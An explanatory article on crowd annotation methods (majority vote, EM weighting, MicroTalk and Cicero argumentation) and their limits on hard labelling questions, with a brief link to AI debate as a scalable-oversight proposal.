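# Structured debate between non-expert annotators, and its link to AI debate

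## Crowd annotation, majority vote and why it fails on hard questions

Structured debate between annotators improves labelling work by having workers who disagree about an answer give each other reasons, and possibly change their minds, before anyone counts the answers. Computer scientists developed it for crowd annotation, the practice of splitting a large labelling job into small questions and paying many non-experts a few cents to answer each one. The workers usually come from online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and many of the labels are used to train and test machine-learning systems. A question might be whether a review is favourable, which of five database entries a name in a news story refers to, or whether a sentence implies that somebody lived in Botswana.

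Workers make mistakes, some from haste and some because the question is hard, so the requester (whoever commissions the job) normally buys several answers to each question. The workers answer alone, and a rule then combines their answers. The simplest rule is majority vote, in which the answer that most workers gave becomes the label. It does reasonably well on ordinary tasks. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) was an early and influential test of Mechanical Turk labels. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) cites it as showing that ten novices voting together can reach 75% accuracy on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text.

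Requesters also check the workers themselves by mixing in gold-standard questions, whose answers the requester already knows and which workers cannot tell apart from the rest. Workers who fail too many are removed, or their answers count for less. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) gave each worker five gold questions after a tutorial, corrected their answers, and removed anyone who failed most of them. The remaining workers then got further sets of five, without feedback and at increasing intervals, and had to keep scoring at least 80% on their latest ten. The resulting labels had a precision of 0.77, meaning that 77% of the facts workers marked as present really were. An earlier project, which labelled the same sentences using looser gold checks and a majority vote of five workers, had a precision of 0.50.

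Much of that gain probably came from the tutorial. A good gold question has an unambiguous answer, which tends to exclude the hardest cases from the test. Gold questions can identify workers who are careless or have misread the instructions, but the requester still has to combine votes on questions that nobody has answered yet.

### The arithmetic of majority vote

If five workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The majority is right when at least three workers are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, since there are ten ways to pick the three. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These probabilities sum to 0.837. With 25 such workers, the majority is right 98% of the time.

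If each worker's chance of being right drops to 0.4, the same three terms come to 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only about 32% of the time. The requester would do better to ask one worker, who is right 40% of the time. With 25 workers, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. Adding workers makes the vote more likely to match the answer a typical worker favors, so it increases the error rate when each worker's chance of being right is below one half.

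The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent (each is more likely right than wrong) and independent. If all 25 workers copied one colleague's answers, their majority would be no more reliable than that colleague. Crowd workers who never see each other's answers do not copy, but they read the same instructions and the same sentence, so a misleading phrase misleads many of them in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in tension, and that the textbook conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on premises nobody has justified. In labelling, this tension arises because the shared guidelines that make workers competent also expose them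 to the same misunderstandings.

### Weighting workers by expectation maximization

Majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. Expectation maximization (EM) aggregation is meant to distinguish them without gold questions. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised the standard version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may never be available.

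Their model gives every worker a table of error rates. For each possible true answer *a* and each possible response *r*, the table holds the probability that the worker says *r* when the truth is *a*. On a yes-or-no task, the table reduces to how often the worker says yes when the answer is yes and how often they say yes when it is no. The error rates, the true answers and the overall frequency of each answer are all unknown. The model assumes that once the true answer is fixed, the workers' responses are independent.

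If the requester knew the true answers, working out the error rates would be simple counting. If the requester knew the error rates, working out the likely answers would be simple probability. EM knows neither, so it starts from a guess, usually the share of votes for each answer, and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Treat the current answers as correct and compute each worker's error rates by comparing their responses with those answers (the maximization step).
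2. Treat those error rates as correct and compute, for every question, how probable each answer is. This means multiplying the answer's overall frequency by the probability that each worker would have responded as they did if it were true (the expectation step).

The procedure repeats both steps until the numbers stop moving.

Weighting workers by their estimated accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose EM converges on accuracies of 0.9 for one worker and 0.6 for each of two others, and that yes and no are equally common. The first worker says yes and the other two say no. The first response favours yes by 9 to 1, and each of the others favours no by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 for yes, so yes has an 80% probability of being correct.

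But the dissenter wins only after earning a good record, which depends on agreeing with the other workers. For example, suppose five workers label ten sentences. Five sentences are plain, and everyone labels them correctly. The other five depend on a rule that four workers have misunderstood in the same way, so only the fifth worker gets them right. EM starts from the vote shares, which favour the four workers' answers on every sentence. Measured against those provisional answers, the four look close to perfect and the fifth looks about half right, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. The next step therefore gives the fifth worker's labels almost no weight. This makes the provisional answers more certain, and EM converges on them with the only worker who understood the rule rated as useless.

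Drapeau and colleagues attribute this failure to EM's search method, which greedily improves the fit and is guaranteed to converge, but not necessarily to the best fit. In this example, though, a better search would not help. In a simplified model where each worker has a single accuracy, if the majority's answers are true, four workers are perfect and one is guessing on ten sentences, so the probability of the observed responses is (1/2)¹⁰. If the fifth worker's answers are true, four workers are guessing on ten sentences each, and the probability is (1/2)⁴⁰. The majority's wrong answers therefore fit the data about a billion times better. This happens because the model assumes independence, and under that assumption the only good explanation for four people agreeing so consistently is that they are right.

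Later versions of the method also estimate how difficult each question is. This can lower the model's confidence on a hard question, but it gives no reason to prefer the minority's answer. Other schemes are designed for cases where the majority is wrong. One, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and favours answers that are more common than predicted. Drapeau and colleagues doubt that such schemes suit yes-or-no questions or problems that need careful reasoning, but they did not test them.

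### A ceiling in practice: ZenCrowd

The best-known report from this period of a limit on crowd accuracy concerns ZenCrowd, a system that linked names in news articles to entries in large public databases. It combined automatic matching with workers' answers, weighting workers by their estimated reliability, as EM does. According to Drapeau and colleagues' account of the original 2012 paper, ZenCrowd could not exceed 85% precision however many workers it used, and this result led some researchers to conclude that crowdsourcing could never come close to perfect accuracy.

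Demartini and colleagues published a longer account of their system the next year, *Large-scale linked data integration* (2013). It describes a test on 25 news articles in which workers chose among five candidate links for each name. Accepting any link that at least two of five US workers had chosen gave a precision of 0.74, and ZenCrowd's weighting raised this to 0.80. Four or five good workers per question gave the best results, and precision fell with more.

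ZenCrowd attributes the fall to adding workers in order of past performance, so that each newcomer was worse than the last. A system that weighted its workers perfectly would avoid this problem, which is different from a shared misunderstanding. ZenCrowd is therefore good evidence that buying more answers stops helping quite early, but weaker evidence about what happens when most workers make the same mistake. A task with a known trap is more useful for studying that.

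### The LivedIn task

Several experiments on argument between workers use the same labelling task, LivedIn. The worker reads a sentence that mentions a person and a place, and decides whether it implies that the person lived there at some time. The rules come from a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which computer programs filled in a database of facts from news text. NIST's *TAC KBP 2013 Slot Descriptions* (2013) shows how far these rules depart from common sense, which makes the task harder than it sounds.

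The text itself has to support the claim that a person lived in a place, with words such as "home" or "grew up". Having a job there is not enough, and being born there is not enough without other supporting language. A stay in prison can count, as can a holiday home the person owns. National politicians are an exception to the rule about jobs, but city politicians are not. A sentence that mentions "U.S. Senator Jesse Helms" supports the conclusion that Helms lived in the United States, but an annotator may not conclude from "Former New York City mayor Rudy Giuliani said" that Giuliani lived in New York City. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) use this pair of rules in *Cicero* to show how deceptive the task is.

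Drapeau and colleagues condensed all this into a paragraph of instructions and an example for their workers. Living in a place meant staying longer than a visit. Anyone who had held national office or played for a national sports team counted as having lived in the country they represented, and so did ambassadors, even though ambassadors live abroad. Workers had to ignore what they already knew about the person and reject any claim that was only likely. In the example sentence, Ian Khama is described as Botswana's president, so the claim that he lived in Botswana counts as true.

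A worker who relies on general knowledge will wrongly say yes to Giuliani and New York, while one who applies the warnings about inference too strictly may wrongly say no to a president because the sentence never mentions a house. Careful annotators can disagree too. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers used the official guidelines to label 200 sentences for LivedIn and three similar relations, and they agreed on 87% before discussing the rest.

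Drapeau and colleagues picked 20 LivedIn sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. The correct answer was always yes, so every mistake was a worker rejecting an inference that the guidelines allowed. They trained new workers on the guidelines, dropped those who got fewer than three of five gold questions right, and had the rest label the 20 sentences alone. The average worker was right 58% of the time. If each worker had had a 58% chance of being right on every sentence, and their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of 25 workers would have been right nearly 80% of the time. But majority vote scored 58%, and expectation maximization (EM) scored 64%. The answers settled after three or four workers, and adding more never took either method above 65%.

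An average can hide this kind of split. Suppose workers have an 80% chance of being right on twelve of the sentences and a 25% chance on the other eight. Their average is 58%, but a large vote will get nearly all of the twelve right and nearly all of the eight wrong, so its accuracy will stay at about 60% however many workers are added. The researchers chose the sentences for their difficulty, so the result is little guide to how well voting works on typical news text, where most sentences are easy. But it does show that on hard questions a requester can train, screen and weight the workers, and pay for more of them, and still get a third of the answers wrong.

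On each sentence that the vote got wrong, some workers had the right answer, and many of them presumably had a reason for it, such as the rule about national officials. Voting discards those reasons. In the experiments in the following sections, workers exchange reasons, which tests whether a correct minority can win or whether a confident majority simply persuades the minority to switch. The minority has a fair chance on LivedIn because a written rule settles most disputes and anyone can quote it, but many other questions have no such rule.

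AI researchers ask a similar question because people increasingly have to judge answers from systems that know more than they do. Polling more people with the same gap in their knowledge would not fill that gap. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. One proposal is to have AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that the debate exposes errors the judge would have missed alone.

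## MicroTalk: one written counter-argument and a chance to reconsider

Drapeau and colleagues built MicroTalk to keep the reasons behind workers' answers, which voting discards. When a worker explains an answer, the system stores the explanation and shows it to later workers who answer the other way. The idea came from Wikipedia, whose editors discuss disagreements on talk pages. A live discussion would have let workers reply to each other, but it would have meant paying people to wait for a partner, so the researchers settled for one-shot argumentation. A worker reads one argument that another worker wrote earlier, then keeps or changes their answer.

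### How the workflow runs

MicroTalk divides the work into three small tasks, each paying five cents:

- **Assess:** the worker reads a sentence and a claim about it, such as that George Bush lived in the United States, and answers True or False.
- **Justify:** the worker explains that answer in a text box of unlimited length.
- **Reconsider:** the worker learns that somebody disagrees, reads that person's justification, and confirms or changes the answer.

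The researchers also promised bonuses for good arguments and for correct final answers, so workers had a reason to write what they believed and to switch only when convinced.

Everyone does the Assess task. The system stores at most one justification for True and one for False on each question, and these determine whether a worker also does the other two tasks. A worker writes a justification if none is stored for their answer, and gets a Reconsider task if one is stored for the opposite answer. If a worker writes a justification but then changes their answer after reading the opposing one, the system deletes the new justification. Workers keep arriving until the question's budget runs out, and majority vote or EM then combines their final answers.

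Suppose five workers start with the answers True, True, False, False, True, and none of them changes their mind:

| Worker | First answer | Tasks | Argument the worker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Assess, Justify | None |
| 2 | True | Assess | None |
| 3 | False | Assess, Justify, Reconsider | Worker 1's |
| 4 | False | Assess, Reconsider | Worker 1's |
| 5 | True | Assess, Reconsider | Worker 3's |

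This takes ten tasks, or 50 cents, and three of the five workers read a counter-argument. Worker 1 has to write a justification before anyone has disagreed. If MicroTalk waited for a disagreement instead, worker 3 would write the first justification, worker 4 would have nothing to reconsider because nobody would have argued for True yet, and only worker 5 would read a counter-argument. That would take eight tasks for one reconsideration, and getting to three would take two more workers and twelve tasks in all. Drapeau and colleagues chose to collect justifications early because this wastes at most one task per question, which happens when everyone agrees.

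The sequence changes if a worker changes their answer. Suppose worker 3 switches to True after reading worker 1's argument. The system deletes worker 3's justification, so worker 4 has to write a new one for False before reconsidering. If worker 4 also switches, no argument for False remains to show worker 5, and all five workers finish on True.

The order in which workers arrive therefore matters a lot. Worker 2 never sees a counter-argument, even though one arrives right afterwards. Worker 1's justification stays until the budget runs out, because a justification is deleted only when its author reconsiders, and worker 1 never gets the chance. If the correct answer were False, workers 1 and 2 would keep their wrong answers, and every later worker who answered correctly would have to read worker 1's mistaken argument. The algorithm has no step that compares two justifications and keeps the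 better one.

Other designs did worse in pilots. In an early version on a different labelling task, workers had to cite numbered rules in their justifications and found this cumbersome. In another, workers who saw an argument for each side before giving any answer were no more likely to choose correctly than workers who saw no arguments. This setup is closer than MicroTalk to a debate before an uncommitted judge, but the researchers gave no figures and the arguments came from ordinary workers. In a third pilot, which tested the Reconsider task itself, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as switched to one after reading a good argument.

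### What writing and reading each contributed

The main test of how argument affects individual workers used ten of the twenty hard LivedIn sentences. One group of 51 workers only assessed the sentences. A second group of 116 assessed every sentence, justified their answers and reconsidered them. The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 71% (p = 0.0003).

But the second group's first answers on each sentence, given before workers saw a counter-argument about it, were already 66% correct. Reconsidering added only five of the twelve points.

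The cause of the other seven points is unclear. Justify came after Assess, so writing a justification could not have improved the answer it defended. Workers may have read more carefully because they knew they would have to explain their answers. They may also have learned the rules from counter-arguments on earlier sentences, in which case argument produced some of the seven points. Or the extra writing may have led less diligent workers to quit. Dropout rates in the two groups did not differ significantly, but Drapeau and colleagues say they cannot rule out this kind of selection.

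A separate experiment from the same year supports the idea that people answer more carefully when they have to give reasons. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgement. A single worker was right 65% of the time without this requirement and 80% with it, even though the researchers ignored the pasted text when scoring. Workers saw no counter-arguments, so they could not have learned from them. A general drift towards one answer could not have produced the gain either, because the correct answers were nearly balanced, with 54% of pages relevant.

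Selection remains possible there too, since workers chose which tasks to do. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked one form of it by separating workers who had completed at least 20 tasks from the rest. They had lost more than half of the original data, but in what remained, both groups were more accurate when they had to supply an excerpt, by 13 points for the inexperienced workers and nearly 16 for the experienced. The requirement added little time for experienced workers, who took 29 seconds per page with it and 27 without. Excerpts improved accuracy less once several people had judged each page. With five workers' judgments combined by EM, accuracy was 92% with excerpts and 86% without.

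So a requester can probably get a good part of MicroTalk's gain by asking for reasons without showing them to anyone. The gain from reading an opponent's argument seems closer to five points. Chen and colleagues later reran the one-shot method and got a similar gain of 6.8 points. The five-point gain was measured under favourable conditions, because the counter-arguments came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run. Choosing those arguments required the correct answers, which a requester labelling new sentences does not have.

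### Better arguments changed more minds, in both directions

Workers' justifications varied widely. One sentence in the set says that the United States should press compromise proposals, and that Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, show little interest in doing so. An accurate worker reasoned that a man with his own secretary of state must be the president, so the rule about national officials applied. Another accurate worker argued carefully for the wrong answer, objecting that Bush might be leading some other country in the negotiation. A less accurate worker wrote only "He was president", which is right but unlikely to persuade anyone who had already answered False.

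To test how much the writing mattered, the researchers wrote their own arguments for five sentences. Workers who reconsidered were randomly shown either one of these or an argument by another worker. The researchers' arguments changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for the workers' arguments. The share of changes that ended on the correct answer did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.92).

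Final accuracy was still higher with the expert arguments, at 80% against 71%, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.08). This is consistent with most changes being improvements, since more changes would then raise accuracy. If the two groups started out equally accurate, a nine-point difference in final accuracy, with change rates of 20% and 46%, implies that roughly two-thirds of changes were to the right answer. In the early pilot, where changes to right and wrong answers were nearly equal in number, more persuasive arguments would have barely raised accuracy.

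### Selecting workers by how they write

That pilot result led the researchers to look for workers who could tell a good argument from a bad one, whom they called discerning workers. Reading questions from the American law-school admission test gave inconsistent results. Selecting people who wrote long justifications worked well, but the researchers doubted that it would carry over to other tasks. They settled on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a readability formula that estimates how many years of American schooling a text demands:

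grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Every worker had justified five gold questions during training. A worker counted as discerning if at least four of those five justifications scored above the median for all workers. In the ten-sentence experiment, discerning workers' first answers were slightly less accurate than those of all workers (63% against 66%), but reconsidering raised their accuracy by 15 points to 78%, compared with a 5-point rise to 71% for all workers.

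Oddly, the formula identifies such people even though it measures only the length of sentences and words, not the quality of reasoning. "He was president" scores about grade 5, while the mistaken suggestion that Bush led some other country scores about grade 12. People who write elaborate sentences may also read other people's arguments more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is as large as 15 points. Drapeau and colleagues applied the filter to data they had already collected, after trying other filters in earlier work, which tends to favour whichever rule fits the sample. They did not recruit a new group of discerning workers for that experiment to check whether the gain held up. Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on MicroTalk, tried the filter in pilots of their own system and reported limited effect and a much smaller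 pool of workers. They also found that, once workers had better training, the readability measure had no significant correlation with initial accuracy. This second finding is less damaging than it sounds, because the original claim was about accuracy after reconsidering, and initial accuracy had been flat across readability levels in the MicroTalk data too.

Studies of other tasks suggest that what workers write is an unreliable guide to how well they judge. In crowd fact-checking, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found only small differences in accuracy between workers who copied text from a web page into their justifications and those who did not. When Kutlu and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts, accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, but they note that the same procedure lowered accuracy in an earlier study.

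A readability filter would be even riskier today, because chatbots can write fluent, complex sentences on request. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers for short explanations and disabled copying to discourage chatbot use, but still rejected 49% of submissions, many for lacking any meaningful explanation. Nobody can now repeat the MicroTalk experiments on the original platform, because Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date for closing Mechanical Turk permanently.

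The filter also accounts for much of MicroTalk's best-known result. In their abstract, Drapeau and colleagues credit argument with improving individual accuracy by 20%, and say that selecting workers with complex explanations improves it even more. The 20 points are the difference between 58% and 78%, but the 78% already includes the selection. In the ten-sentence experiment, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% when workers had to justify their answers, to 71% after they reconsidered, and to 78% when the researchers kept only the discerning workers. The 58% comes from another experiment, which used all twenty sentences.

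### The full workflow at equal cost

Collecting arguments costs money that could instead pay for more votes, so the last experiment compared the complete adaptive workflow, with 37 workers, against 68 workers who only assessed. Both groups worked through all twenty sentences. The researchers then simulated fixed budgets of up to $1.20 per question by drawing workers from each group in random order a thousand times.

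Without the filter, MicroTalk did no better than plain voting at 30 cents a question, which is enough for six votes. With the filter, it reached 77% accuracy at 40 cents. Its best result, 84%, required discerning workers and EM as well as argument. Plain votes stayed at 64% with EM and 58% by majority. On twenty sentences, 84% is about 17 correct and 64% is about 13.

Getting four more sentences right is useful when extra votes don't improve accuracy, but the comparison favors MicroTalk in some ways. The budget covered Assess, Justify and Reconsider tasks but not training, so the simulation could reject workers whose writing was too simple at no cost. A real requester would have to recruit and train those workers first. Workers also spent a median of 25 minutes on the twenty sentences under MicroTalk, against 15 minutes when they only assessed. The thousand simulated runs reshuffled the same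 small group of people, so they show how much the order of arrival matters but not how a different group would have done.

It is a little surprising that EM helped here, since everyone who reconsiders a question may be reading the same stored argument. If that argument is persuasive and wrong, several workers will make the same error, which violates EM's assumption that their errors are independent. The arguments evidently did more good than harm on these sentences.

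### Twenty questions with the same answer

All twenty sentences had the answer True as a by-product of how the researchers chose them. The researchers took sentences that Liu and colleagues had used for five relations between people and places, and ranked them by how far workers' labels had differed from the correct ones. Twenty of the 25 hardest sentences did support LivedIn, so the researchers used those twenty.

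On such a set, a worker's accuracy is the percentage of questions the worker answers True, so anything that made workers more willing to say True would look like an improvement, whether or not they understood the task better. Drapeau and colleagues do not discuss this, but it could have happened in several ways. Someone arguing for True can point to something definite, such as a national office, while someone arguing for False usually has to say that evidence is missing, which may be less persuasive even when it is correct. Workers who had read a few arguments for True might also have concluded that the rules were looser than they had thought, and started saying True to everything.

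Accuracy rose from 66% to 71% after workers read counter-arguments. If workers had switched at random, with a fifth on each side changing their answers, accuracy would have fallen to about 60%. Workers who had said False must therefore have been considerably more willing to switch than workers who had said True. They may have recognised the better argument, or they may have found arguments for True more appealing in general.

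Sentences with the opposite trap, such as the one about Rudy Giuliani and New York, would distinguish these explanations. If workers who read counter-arguments also improved on these, they would be applying the rules better. If they did worse, part of MicroTalk's gain was only a shift towards True.

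## Cicero: how workers are matched and argue over several turns

MicroTalk workers cannot reply to a bad counter-argument. Drapeau and colleagues left live discussion for later work, and Chen and colleagues implemented it in Cicero, which they described in a 2018 preprint and presented in 2019 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Cicero puts two workers who disagree into a private chat, where they can question each other and change their answers. It then pairs them with other people based on their current answers.

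### What a pre-written argument cannot answer

Suppose two workers mark the sentence about Bush and his secretary of state as False. One has forgotten that holding national office counts as living in the country. The other remembers the rule but thinks Bush might lead another country. A stored argument that states the rule may correct the first worker, but it gives the second no reason to switch. A live partner could ask the second worker why they said False, then point out that the sentence is about what the United States should do.

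Chen and colleagues object to one-shot argumentation because workers write their arguments before they know who will read them, so they cannot address a reader's particular mistake. Some misunderstandings also only come out after several messages. These limits matter more when workers' mistakes vary. If most workers who get a sentence wrong have misread the same rule, one good stored argument could correct nearly all of them.

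The difficulty grows with the number of possible answers. On a True-or-False question, an argument against False is also an argument for True. To study questions with more options, Chen and colleagues adapted the word game Codenames. Workers see a list of candidate words and must pick the one that best relates to a positive clue without relating to any negative clue. In a training example, the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". All three candidates fit a positive clue, but "business" also relates to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card".

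A worker who chose "card" could write that cards come in suits. That would not persuade someone who chose "business", since a business suit is an equally good link. The worker would also have to explain what is wrong with "business", and separately what is wrong with "knot" for readers who chose that. The real questions had about seven to ten candidates, so a complete justification would have to refute up to nine alternatives. In a chat, the worker only has to address the word their partner picked.

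Chen and colleagues thought a one-shot version of this task was infeasible and did not run one, so their case here rests on reasoning about the design. As a middle course, a system could store a short rebuttal of each wrong answer and show workers only the one for the answer they chose. Ten candidates would need at most ten rebuttals, and probably fewer, because wrong answers tend to cluster on a few tempting words. This would solve the problem of length, but workers still could not ask questions or reply.

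### The entry test and training in argument

In the first pilots, new workers got a description of the task, the instructions and one sample problem, which they could attempt several times. Many discussions were unproductive because one or both workers lacked a basic understanding of the rules. Timing data showed that many had rushed through the training. Screening with gold questions did not solve the problem, since it removed some weak workers without teaching the rest anything.

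Chen and colleagues therefore adopted the kind of training that Liu and colleagues had used, which teaches and selects workers at the same time. An interactive tutorial introduces one concept at a time, with a question and immediate feedback on each, and workers then take a quiz. Those who score too low repeat the training and retake the quiz with its questions reordered, and the system dismisses them if they run out of attempts. For LivedIn, the quiz had six simple questions and workers had two attempts. They then had to answer three gold questions correctly, each of which a single rule could settle.

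Workers who knew the rules did not always argue well. Many arguments in the pilots fell short of what education researchers call "accountable talk", which is discussion that keeps to shared standards of reasoning. So the training included an exercise in judging arguments. Workers answered a sample LivedIn question and then picked the best justification from a list. Each wrong option illustrated a common fault, such as citing no rule, misstating a rule or inferring too much from the sentence. The feedback explained why the chosen justification was good or bad. Codenames had too many possible answers for such a list, so workers who chose a wrong word saw a model argument against it.

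This exercise could teach workers to write better arguments and make them harder to fool. But Chen and colleagues did not compare discussions with and without the exercise, so its separate effect is unknown.

### The worker pool and the two matching rules

Workers who pass the entry test join a pool. Whenever one of them becomes free, a program called the task assigner chooses what they do next. An assess task asks one worker to answer a question alone and, on LivedIn, to justify the answer. A discussion task brings two workers together to talk about one question, after which both can update their answers and justifications. Requesters can give the assigner priorities, such as keeping waiting times short, but two rules always apply:

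1. **Incompatible answers:** the assigner may pair two workers on a question only if their current answers conflict.
2. **No repeated discussions:** it may not pair two workers on a question that they have already discussed with each other.

The first rule uses workers' current answers, so a worker's possible partners change when the worker changes answers. Someone who switches from False to True can now argue with those who still answer False, but no longer with those who answer True.

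The second rule guarantees that the process ends, because each pair of workers can discuss a question only once. A group of *n* workers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five workers can have at most ten discussions of a question. Without this rule, the assigner could keep matching the same two workers indefinitely if neither changed their mind. New workers create new pairs, so the guarantee holds only once recruitment stops.

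In practice the process often ends well before the limit. If one worker says True, four say False and nobody changes their mind, it stops after four discussions, because the remaining pairs agree. The process can therefore end without consensus, since it stops once every pair that still disagrees has already talked. The requester then has to combine the answers by majority vote or EM. Chen and colleagues note in the preprint that requesters can also stop the process earlier, for instance once agreement on a question reaches a chosen level.

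On a yes-or-no question such as LivedIn, workers who are all wrong have all given the same answer, so the rule about incompatible answers keeps them from discussing it. If each worker has a 25% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, all five members of a group will be wrong 24% of the time (0.75⁵). With ten workers, this falls to 6%. Shared misunderstandings would make both figures higher. Recruiting more workers can still help because it raises the chance that at least one starts with the right answer. On Codenames, though, the assigner can pair two workers who chose different wrong words.

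Some disagreements may also be impossible to settle by discussion because the question leaves out information the workers need. Cicero treats these like any other conflict. *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023), the lead author's dissertation, describes a later system that tries to separate them from disagreements that discussion could settle. Workers rate each item by marking a range on a scale instead of a single point. If individual workers mark wide ranges, the item is probably ambiguous, and the system collects more context. If different workers mark ranges in different places, the system sends the item to discussion.

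### The chat

Chen and colleagues first tried two other layouts, one with posts and replies like a social network and one with separate columns for and against. Pilot workers found both cumbersome, so the final version looks like an ordinary messaging app. It shows the question and both workers' answers, and labels the messages "me" and "partner" instead of giving names. On LivedIn, the chat opens with the justifications the two workers have already written, which helped start conversations. On Codenames, workers begin without prepared justifications, and a menu lets them change their answer as they talk. They may both switch to a word that neither originally chose.

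In the LivedIn pilots, arguments were more convincing when they referred to the task guidelines. But workers did this in different ways, and their partners were often unsure which part of the guidelines they meant. So Chen and colleagues rewrote the guidelines as five rules, each with a short name. One worker argued that the "NonCountry" rule applied because Louisiana is not a country. The earlier MicroTalk pilot that required workers to cite numbered rules had gone badly. In Cicero, citing a rule was optional, and the rules had descriptive names, which are easier to remember than numbers.

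A named rule also makes an argument easier to check, since the partner can reread the rule and see whether it fits. This should favour the correct side, although a mistaken worker can cite a rule too. The pilots showed that citing the guidelines was persuasive, but not that it favoured the correct side.

Either worker can end the chat by indicating that the two have agreed or never will. A worker whose partner has stopped responding can report this when leaving. Once a chat ends, the same two people cannot discuss that question again, even if they stopped too early.

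On LivedIn, workers received 50 cents for taking part in a discussion, whatever they ended up believing. On Codenames, they got another 25 cents if their final answer was correct. Neither arrangement paid workers for winning an argument, so a worker who began to doubt their answer had no financial reason to keep defending it. In this respect Cicero is a peer discussion, unlike a judged debate in which each side must defend an assigned answer.

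Chen and colleagues built Cicero-Sync, a version that requires both workers to be online at once. Workers without a partner wait in a lobby, which shows how many others are online and who may soon be free. They can leave without penalty after completing one discussion or waiting longer than a set time. In the experiments, workers answered all the questions before discussing any. The assigner then started a discussion as soon as the rules allowed one, choosing at random if there were several possible partners.

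### How a minority answer can spread

Suppose Ann correctly says True while Ben, Carl, Dina and Eve say False. If the system paired each worker only once, Ann could convert at most one person, and False would still win by three votes to two. Under Cicero's rules, if Ann persuades Ben, both of them can then argue for True with Carl, Dina and Eve. On LivedIn, Ben can also update his written justification, which then opens his next chat.

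In MicroTalk, too, a good stored argument can reach many workers, but each worker reconsiders a question at most once. Cicero gives workers several chances to change their minds and lets them reply directly to each other's arguments. Chen and colleagues argue that these replies make a correct minority much more likely to win over the majority, without the requester having to recruit a huge crowd.

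The same rules also help wrong answers spread. If Ben persuades Ann in the first discussion, all five workers say False and the process ends. Which outcome is more likely depends on how persuasive each side is.

A simplified model, which Chen and colleagues do not use, illustrates this dependence precisely. Suppose that *n* workers answer a yes-or-no question and *i* of them are right. Each discussion pairs a correct worker with a mistaken one. The correct worker persuades the mistaken one with probability *a*, the mistaken worker persuades the correct one with probability *b*, and otherwise neither changes their answer. Unlike in Cicero, pairs may meet again, and discussions continue until everyone agrees.

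Discussions that change nobody's mind only cause delay. Among the rest, a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) add one correct worker and a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) remove one. The number of correct workers therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who wins or loses one dollar at a time and stops on reaching *n* dollars or going broke. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the gambler's chance of success by looking at what happens after the next bet. Writing P(*i*) for the chance that everyone ends up correct, the same step gives:

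P(*i*) = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × P(*i* + 1) + [*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × P(*i* − 1)

Rearranging this gives:

P(*i* + 1) − P(*i*) = (*b*/*a*) × [P(*i*) − P(*i* − 1)]

So each extra correct worker at the start adds *b*/*a* times as much to the chance of success as the previous one did. The chance is 0 if nobody starts out correct and 1 if everybody does. Adding up the increments between those two points gives:

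P(*i*) = (1 − (*b*/*a*)^*i*) / (1 − (*b*/*a*)^*n*)

If *a* equals *b*, all the increments are the same size, and the chance is simply *i*/*n*.

Take one correct worker in a group of five, with *a* three times *b*. The five increments are in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and 1/81, which sum to 1.494. The first is therefore 1/1.494 of the total, or 67%. The table gives the chance that everyone ends up correct for this and other cases:

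| | 1 of 5 correct at first | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is three times *b* | 67% | 89% | 97% | 99.6% |
| *a* equals *b* | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| *a* is half of *b* | 3% | 10% | 23% | about one in a million |

Re-matching raises average accuracy in this model only if the truth is more persuasive than error. When the two are equally persuasive, the chance that everyone ends up correct equals the share who were correct at the start. Average accuracy does not change, but workers end up agreeing unanimously on every question, which a requester could easily mistake for a sign of reliability.

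Discussion can also lower accuracy on questions that voting already gets right. If three of five workers start out correct, a majority vote gives the right answer. In the model, the group is right after discussion 97% of the time if *a* is three times *b*, but only 23% of the time if *a* is half of *b*. This is a reason to reserve discussion for questions that voting tends to get wrong.

Larger groups make either success or failure more certain, as in Condorcet's theorem. But here, which one becomes more certain depends on whether *a* is greater than *b*, so a group can be very likely to succeed even if only a fifth of its workers start out correct.

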